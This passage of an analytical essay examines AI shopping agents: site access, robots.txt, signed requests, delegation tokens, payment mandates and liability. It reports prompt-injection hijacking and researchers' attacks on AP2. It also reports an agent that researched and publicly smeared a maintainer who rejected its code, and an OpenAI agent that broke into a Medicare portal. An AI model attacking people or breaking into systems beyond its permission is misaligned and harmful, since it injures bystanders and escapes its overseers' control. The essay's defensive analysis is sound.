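The errand test is also hard to apply when a visit has two purposes. Suppose an agent buys the kettle as asked, and its provider keeps the screenshots to train its next model. Wu's exception should cover the training, because the user asked only for a kettle. But the shop would see the same clicks whether or not the provider kept the screenshots. Wu replies that a site can study the requests it receives and get the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. A shop with four employees can't afford that, though Amazon can.

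Wu would also not count an agent's disguise against its provider if the agent was still doing what its user wanted. That may be right for a hacking statute, but it seems too lenient ethically. A shop that doesn't know it is serving an agent can't take extra care, and the rule would reward nondisclosure, which is already common.

Retailers mainly reply that an agent with a customer's permission doesn't automatically have the shop's. Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, who said that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared this to the relationship between food delivery apps and restaurants. But a delivery app usually advertises the restaurant's food to the public and handles orders from many customers. An agent working in one customer's account is closer to a friend who collects the customer's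 takeaway, and a restaurant that turned the friend away would owe the customer some explanation.

Trade groups for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs in the appeal. The opinion quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief at length but doesn't discuss theirs, so the ruling contains almost nothing about websites that don't sell goods.

### Good and bad reasons to refuse

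The customer can argue that she has an account, that the shop has agreed to sell to her, and that she wants help with something she is allowed to do herself.

Amazon has a real claim to control its property, since it pays for the servers and has to deal with whatever goes wrong on them. Goldman points out that site owners need the power to refuse visitors so they can fend off attacks, but that they will claim more power than they need. If every site could make its conditions legally binding, people would have to check for permission before doing ordinary things online. Site owners can set rules because the site is theirs, but they still need a reason for a rule against a customer's chosen helper.

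Security is a good reason for refusing an agent when the risk is specific. A malicious product page might hijack an agent that has logged in to a customer's account, and the shop could then face a demand for a refund. Amazon has complained that Muse, the assistant Meta launched in September 2026, doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage.

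A risk like this justifies refusing an agent that handles passwords badly, or requiring the customer to approve the payment herself, but not refusing every outside agent. Amazon also runs a service called Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers, so it evidently believes that an agent can shop safely enough.

The most awkward reason for refusing agents is advertising income. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers such as Amazon to resist agents because they want to keep human attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to suggest extra purchases. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity has made the same accusation, complaining of "the pervasive advertising" that Amazon shows its customers. Amazon objects instead that agents bypass its personalised recommendations and show people products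 without regard to their shopping history.

A human customer has no duty to look at advertisements, and it's hard to see why sending an agent would give her one. Amazon also still makes the sale. A website that sells nothing has a much stronger case for refusing agents. Suppose a comparison site earns a commission whenever someone clicks through to a phone network. If a customer's agent reads the site's table and then goes straight to the network, the site earns nothing for its work. A news publisher is in the same position when an agent summarises an article for someone who never sees the page. Such sites could reasonably refuse an agent that won't pay for access or send its user to them.

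The worst reason to refuse an agent is to keep customers from leaving. The phone customer's old network makes money from people who find it too tedious to compare prices, and banning agents would keep it tedious. How easily she can go elsewhere also matters. If a small kettle shop refuses her agent, she can use plenty of others, but a ban by a very large marketplace or her only broadband provider leaves her with much less choice. It would make sense to hold those companies to a higher standard before they may refuse an agent that identifies itself and behaves well.

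### Does robots.txt apply to an agent that a person sends?

Websites have had a way to ask automated visitors to keep out since 1994. A site publishes a plain text file called robots.txt, in which each entry names a program, or uses an asterisk for all programs, and lists the pages it should avoid. A shop that wanted every bot to leave its customer accounts alone could write:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
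```

A website's robots.txt file is a notice that works only if a program is built to look for it and follow it. The technical standard for these files, published in 2022, states that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

Engineers designed robots.txt for crawlers, programs that work through large numbers of pages, typically to build a search index. Companies disagree about whether it also applies to a program that opens a page because someone has just asked for it. Google and Perplexity have told website owners that their tools for such requests generally ignore robots.txt because a user asked for the page. Anthropic says its equivalent tool obeys the file.

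Google and Perplexity's position has some logic, because a person using an ordinary browser doesn't consult robots.txt either. But a person might read five pages to choose a phone contract, while her agent might read three hundred, and the site's owner gets no advertising income from the agent's visits. The file also can't express a distinction that many owners care about, because it can name programs and pages but not purposes. A shop can't use it to allow agents that buy things and exclude those that only copy its prices, unless they go by different names.

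A sensible compromise would be to treat the agent like its user when it opens a few pages for an immediate task, and like a crawler when it collects pages in bulk or its provider keeps them for later use. The site would have to trust the agent's description of what it is doing, though digitally signed requests can prove which product sent them. Neither measure would have resolved Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, because Amazon had refused permission directly, which is clearer than any robots.txt file.

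### Negotiated entry

Companies are now settling some of these questions between themselves. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, let Muse in.

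By late November Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to the block, with advertising and search among the main issues, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). An agreement could give Muse's users their access back. But if Meta agreed to show them Amazon's sponsored products, for example, Muse would be working partly for Amazon, and users would need to be told. Someone who runs a free agent on her own laptop has no company to negotiate for her.

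## How can others check who an agent is and what it may do?

A website that admits some agents and refuses others needs a way to tell them apart. Similarly, the phone customer's old network shouldn't release her number to software just because it knows her name. Between them, the old and new networks may want to know which software is contacting them, whether she gave it permission, what she agreed to buy and, if something goes wrong, what the agent did.

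Most methods of checking who an agent is and what it may do use digital signatures. The signer uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute a code from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If the code passes, someone who holds the private key signed the message, and nobody has changed the message since.

| Check | Who signs what | What the receiver learns | What it still can't know |
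|---|---|---|---|
| Which software sent this? | The agent's provider signs each web request | Whose key signed the request | Whether any customer asked for it |
| Who gave permission? | The service that holds her account signs an access token | Which customer let which agent do what, and until when | Whether the agent understood her |
| What did she agree to buy? | She or her agent's provider signs her limits, and the seller signs the order | Whether the order fits those limits | Whether she read them |
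| What did the agent do? | The company that runs the agent signs its log | Whether anyone has altered the log since | Whether the entries were true and complete to begin with |

### Which software sent the request?

In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9421, a general method for signing web requests. The sender chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the site's address, the page and the time. The sender also adds an expiry time and the name of its key, then attaches the signature. The site looks up the public key, which the agent's provider publishes, and uses it to check the signature.

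ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests, so a site that wants to serve it can let the real one in and turn impostors away.

The signature protects only the parts of the request it covers. If it covers the site's address but not the page, someone who intercepts the request could reuse the signature on another page of the same site. A careful sender therefore makes the signature expire within a minute or so and includes a number the site will accept only once.

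A site can learn very little from a missing signature, because the browsers people use don't sign their requests either. An agent can try to pass for a human by leaving the signature out, and a site that refused every unsigned visitor would lose nearly all its customers. Signed requests therefore help sites admit honest agents more than they help them block dishonest ones.

The signature also identifies a key, not the software using it. If OpenAI replaced the model inside ChatGPT Agent, the phone network would still receive valid signatures from the same key.

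### Acting as the customer or on her behalf

The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the foundation, argues that agents should stop impersonating their users. If the bill-saving agent logs in with the customer's password, it can do everything she can, and she can stop it only by changing the password. If the agent has its own limited permission, the network can record both her identity and the agent's, and refuse anything she didn't allow. She can also cancel that permission without changing her password.

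When an app needs to read someone's calendar, the calendar company already asks that person to log in and agree, then gives the app an access token to use instead of a password. The usual standard for this is OAuth. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending OAuth so that a service can check whether it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

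They would also let a credential describe what the agent can't do. In one of their examples, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full records, including a video assessment that the agent can't process because it handles only text. The agent suggests a diagnosis anyway, with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the credential had described the agent as text-only, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

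An agent can hold a limited permission only if the service offers one. Agents that click through web pages, as Comet does, generally use the customer's logged-in account. South warns that these agents bypass the controls that services build for other software. If the old network doesn't offer access tokens, the customer has to give the agent access to her whole account or make the switch herself.

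### A token for the phone contract

Suppose the old network does offer tokens. The customer logs in to its website and approves her agent's request, and the network signs a token for the agent. The agent then hires a specialist sub-agent, run by another company, to get the code that transfers her number. The sub-agent doesn't need to see her bills, so it should receive a narrower token.

| | Main agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
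|---|---|---|
| Customer | Account 4821 | Account 4821 |
| Who may use it | The bill-saving agent | The code-request agent, hired by the bill-saving agent |
| What it allows | Read bills; request the transfer code | Request the transfer code once |
| Phone number | Ending 207 | Ending 207 |
| Expires | 18:00 today | 14:15 today |

If the sub-agent asks for the code that gives up her number, or for any code for her brother's line, the network refuses. This would prevent the mistake in the earlier examples, where the customer lost her number, even if the agent were still as likely to confuse the two codes. But the main agent also drafts the request for permission. If it confuses the codes there and she approves the request without noticing, the network will issue a valid token for the wrong code.

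The network also has to make sure that the sub-agent can't remove the extra limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, suggest "delegation capability tokens" that would build on existing designs, one of which is called a macaroon. In a macaroon, the network computes a seal from the token and a secret key. The main agent then uses that seal as the key for a second seal, which covers the new limit:

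first seal = *f*(network's secret key, original token)

second seal = *f*(first seal, new limit)

The main agent passes on the original token, the new limit and the second seal, but not the first seal. The sub-agent can add further limits in the same way. It can't remove the main agent's limit, because that would take the first seal, which can't be worked out from the second. The network has the secret key, so it can repeat both steps and then check the request against every limit.

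Spending limits are harder to pass on, because narrowing each permission doesn't limit the total. If the main agent may spend £30 and gives three sub-agents £20 each, each one has a lower limit than the main agent, but together they can spend £60. Either their limits must add up to no more than £30, or someone has to keep a running total.

### What did the customer agree to buy?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates to show that a user approved a purchase. Its April 2026 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the seller, while a payment mandate covers how she will pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

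If the phone customer is present at the end, she approves the final order herself. If she wants the agent to finish without her, she approves limits in advance. For example, she might let it buy either of two 12-month plans from any of three networks, as long as the first payment is no more than £20 and it buys by 18:00 today.

1. The agent drafts mandates containing these limits, and a screen that doesn't rely on AI shows them to her.
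2. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The agent chooses a plan at £18 a month, and the new network signs the order.
4. The agent signs final mandates for that order. They contain a hash of it, a short code computed from the order that would change if anyone altered it.
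5. The company that holds her card details checks the price and the seller against her limits, and releases a payment credential for this order. The new network checks that the plan is one she allowed.
6. The new network and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the agent had chosen a plan with a first payment of £35, the company holding her card details would have had to refuse it at step 5. A $500 limit would have stopped the purchase of the $900 phone in the same way.

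Ordinary code must carry out all these checks, even if a company uses an AI agent for the rest of the sale. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol is meant to limit the damage a manipulated agent can do.

But it can enforce only the limits that someone has written down. The documentation defines limits on amounts, total budgets, frequency, dates, sellers and items, but not on contract length. A £20 payment limit would allow a two-year plan at £18 a month, which commits the customer to £432. The list of allowed plans would protect her, as long as the 12-month and 24-month versions had different product codes. Developers can also add new kinds of limit, and contract length would be a sensible one.

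It also matters whose key signs the mandates at step 2. AP2 allows the customer to sign with her own key, or the agent's provider to sign for her if the companies checking the mandates trust that provider. Having the provider sign is probably easier for customers. But if she later disputes the purchase with the provider, the main evidence that she agreed will be the provider's own signature. Using her key would be fairer for a commitment as long as a phone contract.

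Other payment protocols address different parts of the problem. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests to show a seller that an agent is genuine. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol connects an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout and uses a Stripe payment token. Google's AP2 is broader because it also records what the user approved and under what conditions. A shop could reasonably want both Visa's check and Google's, since a genuine agent can still buy something its user never asked for.

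### What did the agent do?

If the customer loses her number anyway, she will want to see what happened. A company can make its log tamper-evident by linking the entries together. Each entry gets a code computed from its own text and the previous entry's code:

code for entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, code for entry *n* − 1)

Suppose entry 40 records that the agent requested the wrong code, and someone at the bill-saving service later changes the entry to show the right one. The log's code for entry 40 no longer matches, and neither does any later code in the log. The service could still hide the change by recomputing and signing all the later codes. To prevent this, it can send the log's latest code every hour to an outsider, such as an auditor or the customer. The outsider can then detect any later change to the entries up to that point.

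Linking the entries doesn't show that they were true when they were written. The service could have recorded the wrong request or left it out. The best remedy is to compare the log with one that somebody else keeps, and the old network should have its own record of which code the agent asked for. AP2's signed receipts similarly let a customer compare the seller's version with her agent's. The specification leaves others to decide how long companies must keep this evidence and how they should use it in a dispute.

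In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call for tamper-proof records of all agent actions. They acknowledge that such records wouldn't settle who is liable, but argue that they would make the question manageable. That seems right for a payment or a cancelled contract. But a permanent record of everything an agent did could reveal far more about its user than is needed to settle a dispute. The 2026 delegation paper suggests that when a task involves sensitive data, a trusted service could confirm the agent's progress without sharing the raw log.

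### What Google DeepMind researchers propose

The two Google DeepMind papers describe how agents with no shared history could decide whether to deal with each other. *Virtual Agent Economies*, which Iason Gabriel co-wrote, proposes giving each agent a lasting identifier linked to its public keys. Marketplaces and other agents would then give it signed credentials about its past work. For example, a marketplace might certify that the bill-saving agent had completed a thousand switches. A new customer's agent could check the signature, but it would still have to trust the marketplace to have told the truth.

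*Intelligent AI Delegation* extends this idea to chains of agents. Whoever assigned a task would check the work and then give the agent a signed receipt. These receipts would form the agent's reputation, and agents with good reputations would get higher spending limits and less supervision. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, software would cancel its permissions and those of any agents it had delegated work to.

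Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. A phone agent that took on only customers with a single line could have a perfect record and still handle family packages badly. Rivals could also damage its reputation by falsely reporting failures. The proposed remedies include credentials for particular skills, from issuers the receiver trusts, and a panel of people or AI agents to settle disputes.

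When one agent hires another, it would have to check that agent's work and send a signed report back up the chain. The main agent couldn't blame the sub-agent for the wrong code. The paper also proposes "liability firebreaks", points in a long chain where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept that responsibility.

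Tasks would also have to be divided into parts that someone can check. It is easy to check whether the sub-agent obtained the transfer code for the number ending 207, but much harder to check whether the main agent found the best contract. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that some tasks are hard to check because they depend on taste and judgement. They also worry that thorough checks will cost enough to make safety a luxury, and want a minimum level of reliability for every user.

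Neither paper tests its proposals. Signatures, access tokens and macaroons are established techniques, but the papers don't show that markets of agents would produce honest reputations or that cancelling permissions along a chain would work quickly enough. The delegation paper describes its proposed changes to existing protocols as illustrative examples. Both papers are more useful as lists of what such a system would need than as evidence that one would work.

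### When every signature is valid

Suppose a customer asks for a "better" contract because she has no signal in her kitchen. The agent interprets this as a request for a cheaper one and drafts a mandate for a 12-month plan with 20GB of data at £18 a month. Under AP2, the agent should repeat back its understanding of the request when the user plans to be absent. She sees the price and approves. The signatures correctly show what she approved, but the plan doesn't fix the signal in her kitchen. She would have had a better chance of spotting the mistake if the summary had included her reason for switching.

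A manipulated agent also keeps its valid credentials. If hidden text on a comparison site leads the agent to choose a worse contract, the agent can still sign the order with its own key. Computer scientists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, identified 48 threats to AP2, eight of them high-risk in at least one of the setups they considered. They found no complete public AP2 deployment to examine, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They concluded that if someone has manipulated the agent beforehand, a purchase can have valid signatures and still not reflect what the user wanted. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) adds that AP2's limits restrict a manipulated agent only if the developer has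 filled them in.

A £20 limit on each payment is useful because it prevents a hijacked agent from emptying the customer's bank account all at once. But it doesn't stop the agent from revealing her address or phone bills, so she also needs limits on what the agent can read.

South finds that OAuth works well when a single organisation controls both the agents and the services they use, and less well when a task spans organisations. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found no deployed standard for checking a chain of delegation from one agent to a second and then to a third. AP2's current specification excludes delegation between shopping agents.

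A macaroon can stop a sub-agent from removing a limit, but the companies still have to agree on what the limit means. One company might treat "request the transfer code" as permission to request it once, and another as permission to keep trying. They also need rules for cancelling permissions. If the customer changes her mind at 14:05, the sub-agent's token stays valid until 14:15 unless the network checks a live list of cancelled tokens. Until such rules exist, tokens that expire quickly are a good precaution.

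A company can run thousands of copies of the same agent at once, and they can all use the same product key. If one copy goes wrong, the phone network may have to block them all, including those working properly for other customers. Giving each copy its own identifier would let the network block only the faulty one. Otsuka and colleagues report that mature technology already does this for ordinary software, but it proves only which program is running, not what the program will do next.

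Separate identifiers don't prevent unfairness either. If a network offers one free SIM card per agent, one person could start ten thousand agents and claim ten thousand cards. The network would do better to limit the offer to one card per person, but it would then need to know that a different person is behind each agent.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

Proof-of-personhood systems aim to show that a real and unique person is behind an account without revealing who that person is. Tomašev and colleagues describe two approaches. BrightID relies on a person's connections to already verified users. Worldcoin scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and turns each scan into a unique code. South and colleagues propose linking such proofs to an agent's permissions, so that an online space meant for humans could still admit an agent sent by a verified person.

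Proof that a person exists doesn't show that she approved a particular purchase. She might also have sold her credential to someone who runs many agents. People who don't want a company to scan their eyes should have another way to qualify, especially for something as basic as phone service.

Other methods hide details that the receiver doesn't need. AP2 uses selective disclosure, which works roughly as follows. The signer adds a different random number to each fact in the mandate, computes a hash of each combination, and signs the list of hashes. The agent then shows each company only the facts it needs, along with their random numbers. The company recomputes those hashes and checks that they are on the signed list. So the new network can confirm that the customer allowed it as a seller without learning which rivals she also allowed.

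Without the random numbers, a company that saw only the hash of her spending limit could work out the limit by hashing every amount from £1 to £100 until one matched. AP2 also lets the signer add fake hashes so that a company can't count the hidden facts.

The payment limit goes to the payment companies, so the network doesn't need to see that she would have paid £20 for an £18 plan. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a network that processes its own payments may still see her limit, even if the two mandates are separate.

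Selective disclosure doesn't necessarily prevent the tracking that worries Flanagan, because companies that receive the same signed list can compare signatures and realise that they share a customer. Giving each site a different credential and identifier avoids this. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and private life, but a separate one for each site would protect her better.

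Tomašev and colleagues also recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that its user has enough money for a purchase without revealing her balance. It could also create a new proof for each site so that the sites couldn't use the proofs to link her visits. These proofs take extra computing time and still depend on a trustworthy source for the underlying information, such as a bank that signs her balance.

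Even with these methods, the customer must tell a company what it needs to know, such as the name and address that the new network may need for a credit check. The methods help her most while she is still comparing offers.

### Who controls the credentials?

Anyone who relies on credentials also depends on whoever issues them. If large shops accept only agents from a short list of approved providers, someone who runs a free agent at home may be unable to buy anything with it, however well it behaves. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that governments might even make transactions with unregistered agents illegal. An issuer could then bar an agent from all legal transactions by cancelling its credentials.

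If a shop contacts the issuer every time it checks a credential, the issuer can also build a history of where the customer shops. Shops can avoid this by downloading a list of cancelled credentials and checking it themselves.

The companies that develop the standards have interests of their own. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group best known for working to replace passwords, announced two groups to develop standards for agents. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the authentication group at its launch, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. These companies have much of the necessary expertise, but several also sell agents or process payments, and Amazon is in court over a rival's shopping agent.

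This doesn't show that they will write unfair rules, but it is a good reason to separate the technical standard from decisions about whom to trust. Shops could accept credentials from several issuers, and each issuer could publish its criteria, give reasons when it refuses an agent and allow appeals. Customers and small developers should have a say in those criteria, because they have the most to lose from a list that only large companies can join.

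### Standards and adoption

Standards bodies have made the most progress on identifying software and the least on long chains of delegation. In a report dated 28 April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found that no single standard covered everything an agent needs.

| Body | Work on agents | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Signed web requests | General standard published in 2024 |
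| IETF | Draft design for agent identity, called AIMS | Security sections unfinished in April 2026 |
| OpenID Foundation | Ways to show that an agent acts on a user's behalf | White paper in October 2025; proposals only partly meet agents' needs |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), US | Concept paper on agent identity and an AI Agent Standards Initiative | Concept paper had five focus areas but no instructions for developers in April 2026 |
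| FIDO Alliance | User instructions, agent authentication and payments | Work under way in April 2026 |

The FIDO Alliance's payments work builds on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google to record what users have authorised. This may help prevent payment companies from building incompatible systems, though Google helped develop both AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

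Consent remains a problem for the OpenID Foundation's approach. South expects people to face thousands of permission requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. One of the foundation's existing methods sends each request to the user for approval, which Otsuka and colleagues think can't keep up with agents. Approving limits in advance means fewer requests, but the user then has to foresee what the agent will need.

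Adoption figures are sparse and measure different things. Only one of the thirty agents in the 2025 index was known to sign its web requests. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which are like a password that several programs use. These figures are second-hand and mostly concern agents inside companies, but they suggest that many organisations would struggle to work out which of their agents did something, let alone prove it to outsiders.

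## What if nobody can tell who sent the agent?

Signed requests and access tokens work only if whoever runs an agent wants others to recognise it. In February 2026 an agent with no known owner attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts.

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, which people download about 130 million times a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's first blog post about the incident, says the volunteers were receiving so much poor AI-written code that they had begun to require a human contributor who understood each change. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change on GitHub, the website where the volunteers manage the code, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then studied his past contributions and searched the web for personal information about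 him. On 11 February it published a post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition and included some invented details.

Shambaugh explained in his series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had reserved that task for new programmers to learn on, even though describing it took him longer than doing it would have. The maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth making anyway. But about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's post and hadn't read his.

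GitHub's records show that the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. Nobody could have directed it for that whole period, although someone could have been at the keyboard for the hour or two that the post took.

The person who deployed the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. Its deployer switched between AI models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction to push back when necessary.

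Shambaugh finds the denial plausible, but the deployer chose the personality file, gave the agent a place to publish, and left it running for six days after the attack. The deployer says that when the agent reported negative feedback, they replied only that it should "act more professional".

### What Shambaugh could do about it

Shambaugh published a reply, which he thinks worked. He also asked the deployer to shut down the agent, which later stopped. The deployer apologized "if" the experiment had harmed him.

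A lawsuit would have been difficult. In March 2026 Shambaugh told Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he would have needed one court order to make GitHub reveal an email address and another to make Google reveal who owned it, and might still not have found the person. He also said that he didn't consider the post libellous, although his blog had called it defamatory, because he thought the false parts weren't damaging enough and some of the damaging parts were true. So knowing who deployed the agent might not have won him any money, but it would have given him someone to press for a correction, and given other people a reason to distrust that person's next agent.

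In the same week, the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Readers complained, the site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh points out that accountability worked in this case because everyone knew whom to blame.

MJ Rathbun disclosed on its website that it was an AI, so Shambaugh knew he wasn't dealing with an obsessive person who might come after him. But the disclosure didn't help him find the deployer, which illustrates why disclosing that an agent is an AI isn't enough when the agent harms a stranger.

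### A known company and a late email

OpenAI took nearly three months to tell anyone in Australia what its agent had done there, though it didn't hide behind an anonymous account. In June 2026, OpenAI staff were using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

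| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
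| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. The public learned of the breach around 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement.

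Even a perfect system for tracing agents wouldn't have shortened this delay, because Services Australia didn't know there was anything to trace. Shambaugh knew about the attack on the day it appeared but didn't know who was behind it, so a law requiring prompt notice wouldn't have helped him. Victims need to learn both that they were harmed and who is behind it, and a measure that helps with one may not help with the other.

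A reporting deadline would have helped only partly in Australia. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the incident, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it did. The first 54 days would have passed anyway, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs. A deadline that starts on discovery also gives a company some reason not to look hard for breaches. The law would need to require monitoring as well, and specify where reports should go, since an urgent warning can easily sit unread in an inbox for the public.

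The government commissioned PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, which also considers AI risks beyond this breach. The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This is weaker than the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), which suggests that the government has settled the matter. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation due in 2027.

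The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences generally punish an organisation for not stopping a wrong committed on its behalf, unless it had reasonable safeguards. An offence like this would suit the Medicare case. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional, and a prosecutor might find it very hard to prove that anyone there meant the agent to break in. It would be much easier to examine whether the company had sensible controls on an agent it was running without the usual safeguards.

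### The ship that can be sued

Both agents had someone behind them, but Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider one that doesn't in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. All four authors work at Google DeepMind, and one is also affiliated with the University of Toronto. In their hypothetical example, someone builds an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. The owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it harms someone.

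Leibo and colleagues suggest that the law could treat an agent whose sender can't be identified as a person for some purposes. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because it is useful, and they argue that a society can grant some of these without the rest. Property rights already work this way, since a tenant farmer can grow crops on a field but not sell the field. Similarly, an agent could be sued without being able to vote, or could make contracts without anyone believing that it has feelings. People usually argue about AI personhood by asking whether an AI is conscious or rational, but Leibo and colleagues think that question is unlikely to settle anything practical.

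Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage in a foreign port while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so courts allow a claim against the ship itself. Officials "arrest" the ship so it can't leave, and if the owner doesn't come to defend it and pay, the court can sell it and give the money to the victim. The court doesn't have to believe that the ship did wrong morally, and applying the same approach to agents wouldn't require deciding whether software can deserve blame.

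Leibo and colleagues also describe the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor, and its legal status mainly concerns what people owe to it. The river therefore has something closer to rights than to the ship's duties, so the two have little in common as legal persons.

For any of this to work, the agent needs what the paper calls an address, which is a stable name or location that lets others identify it, contact it and make it face consequences. People have bodies and identity documents, and companies have registered offices. An agent might have an entry in an official register or a cryptographic key. The address has to keep working after the owner dies or disappears.

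### What would it mean to punish an agent?

The paper names two sanctions. A court could seize the money the agent runs on, or order the "arrest" of its core software. Suppose an ownerless agent that sells a phone-switching service has £3,000 in its account and causes a small business to lose £20,000. A claim modelled on those against ships might go as follows.

1. The business files a claim against the agent's address, perhaps a registration number or the public key linked to its account.
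2. The court publishes a notice so that anyone with a stake in the agent, such as an heir, can come and defend it.
3. If nobody comes and the business proves its case, the court rules against the agent.
4. The court orders the payment company to hand over the £3,000, and the hosting company, which rents out the server, to stop the program and keep a copy as evidence.

The business gets back 15% of its loss. A ship is often worth enough to cover the rest, but the agent's code may be worth nothing, especially if it is open source.

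The court can act on the agent only by giving orders to a payment company and a hosting company, both run by people, and the sanction fails if either is out of reach. If the agent keeps its money in a cryptocurrency and the key exists only on its own server, there is no payment company to order, and the host would have to find the key.

### Objections to suing the software

**Owners could hide behind legal personhood.** Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that making machines legal persons could shield the people behind them from liability. A company could give an agent £3,000, send it to do something risky, and tell the victims to sue the agent. Leibo and colleagues have a partial reply, because maritime law developed to deal with owners who hide, and they propose this kind of personhood chiefly for agents whose owners are missing or impossible to identify.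 But an owner who stands to lose only £3,000, rather than a ship, has little reason to come forward. Limiting the rule to untraceable owners would also reward those who make themselves untraceable, as MJ Rathbun's deployer tried to do. The law would at least have to ensure that a claim against the agent never replaces a claim against a person.

**Seizure may not deter software.** Arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, but an ownerless agent has nobody to pressure. Training agents to value their money might make seizure a deterrent, but it would also create the conflict of interest with users that Kolt warned about. Seizure can still compensate a victim and stop a harmful program, which is reason enough to allow it.

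Arresting an agent would be less effective than arresting a ship, which can be in only one harbour at a time. If ten copies of an agent run on servers in ten countries, a court that arrests one leaves nine running. An address helps somewhat, because it attaches duties to a name and an account rather than to code. A copy running without the address would lose the money and any customers who checked it, but it could still write an abusive blog post.

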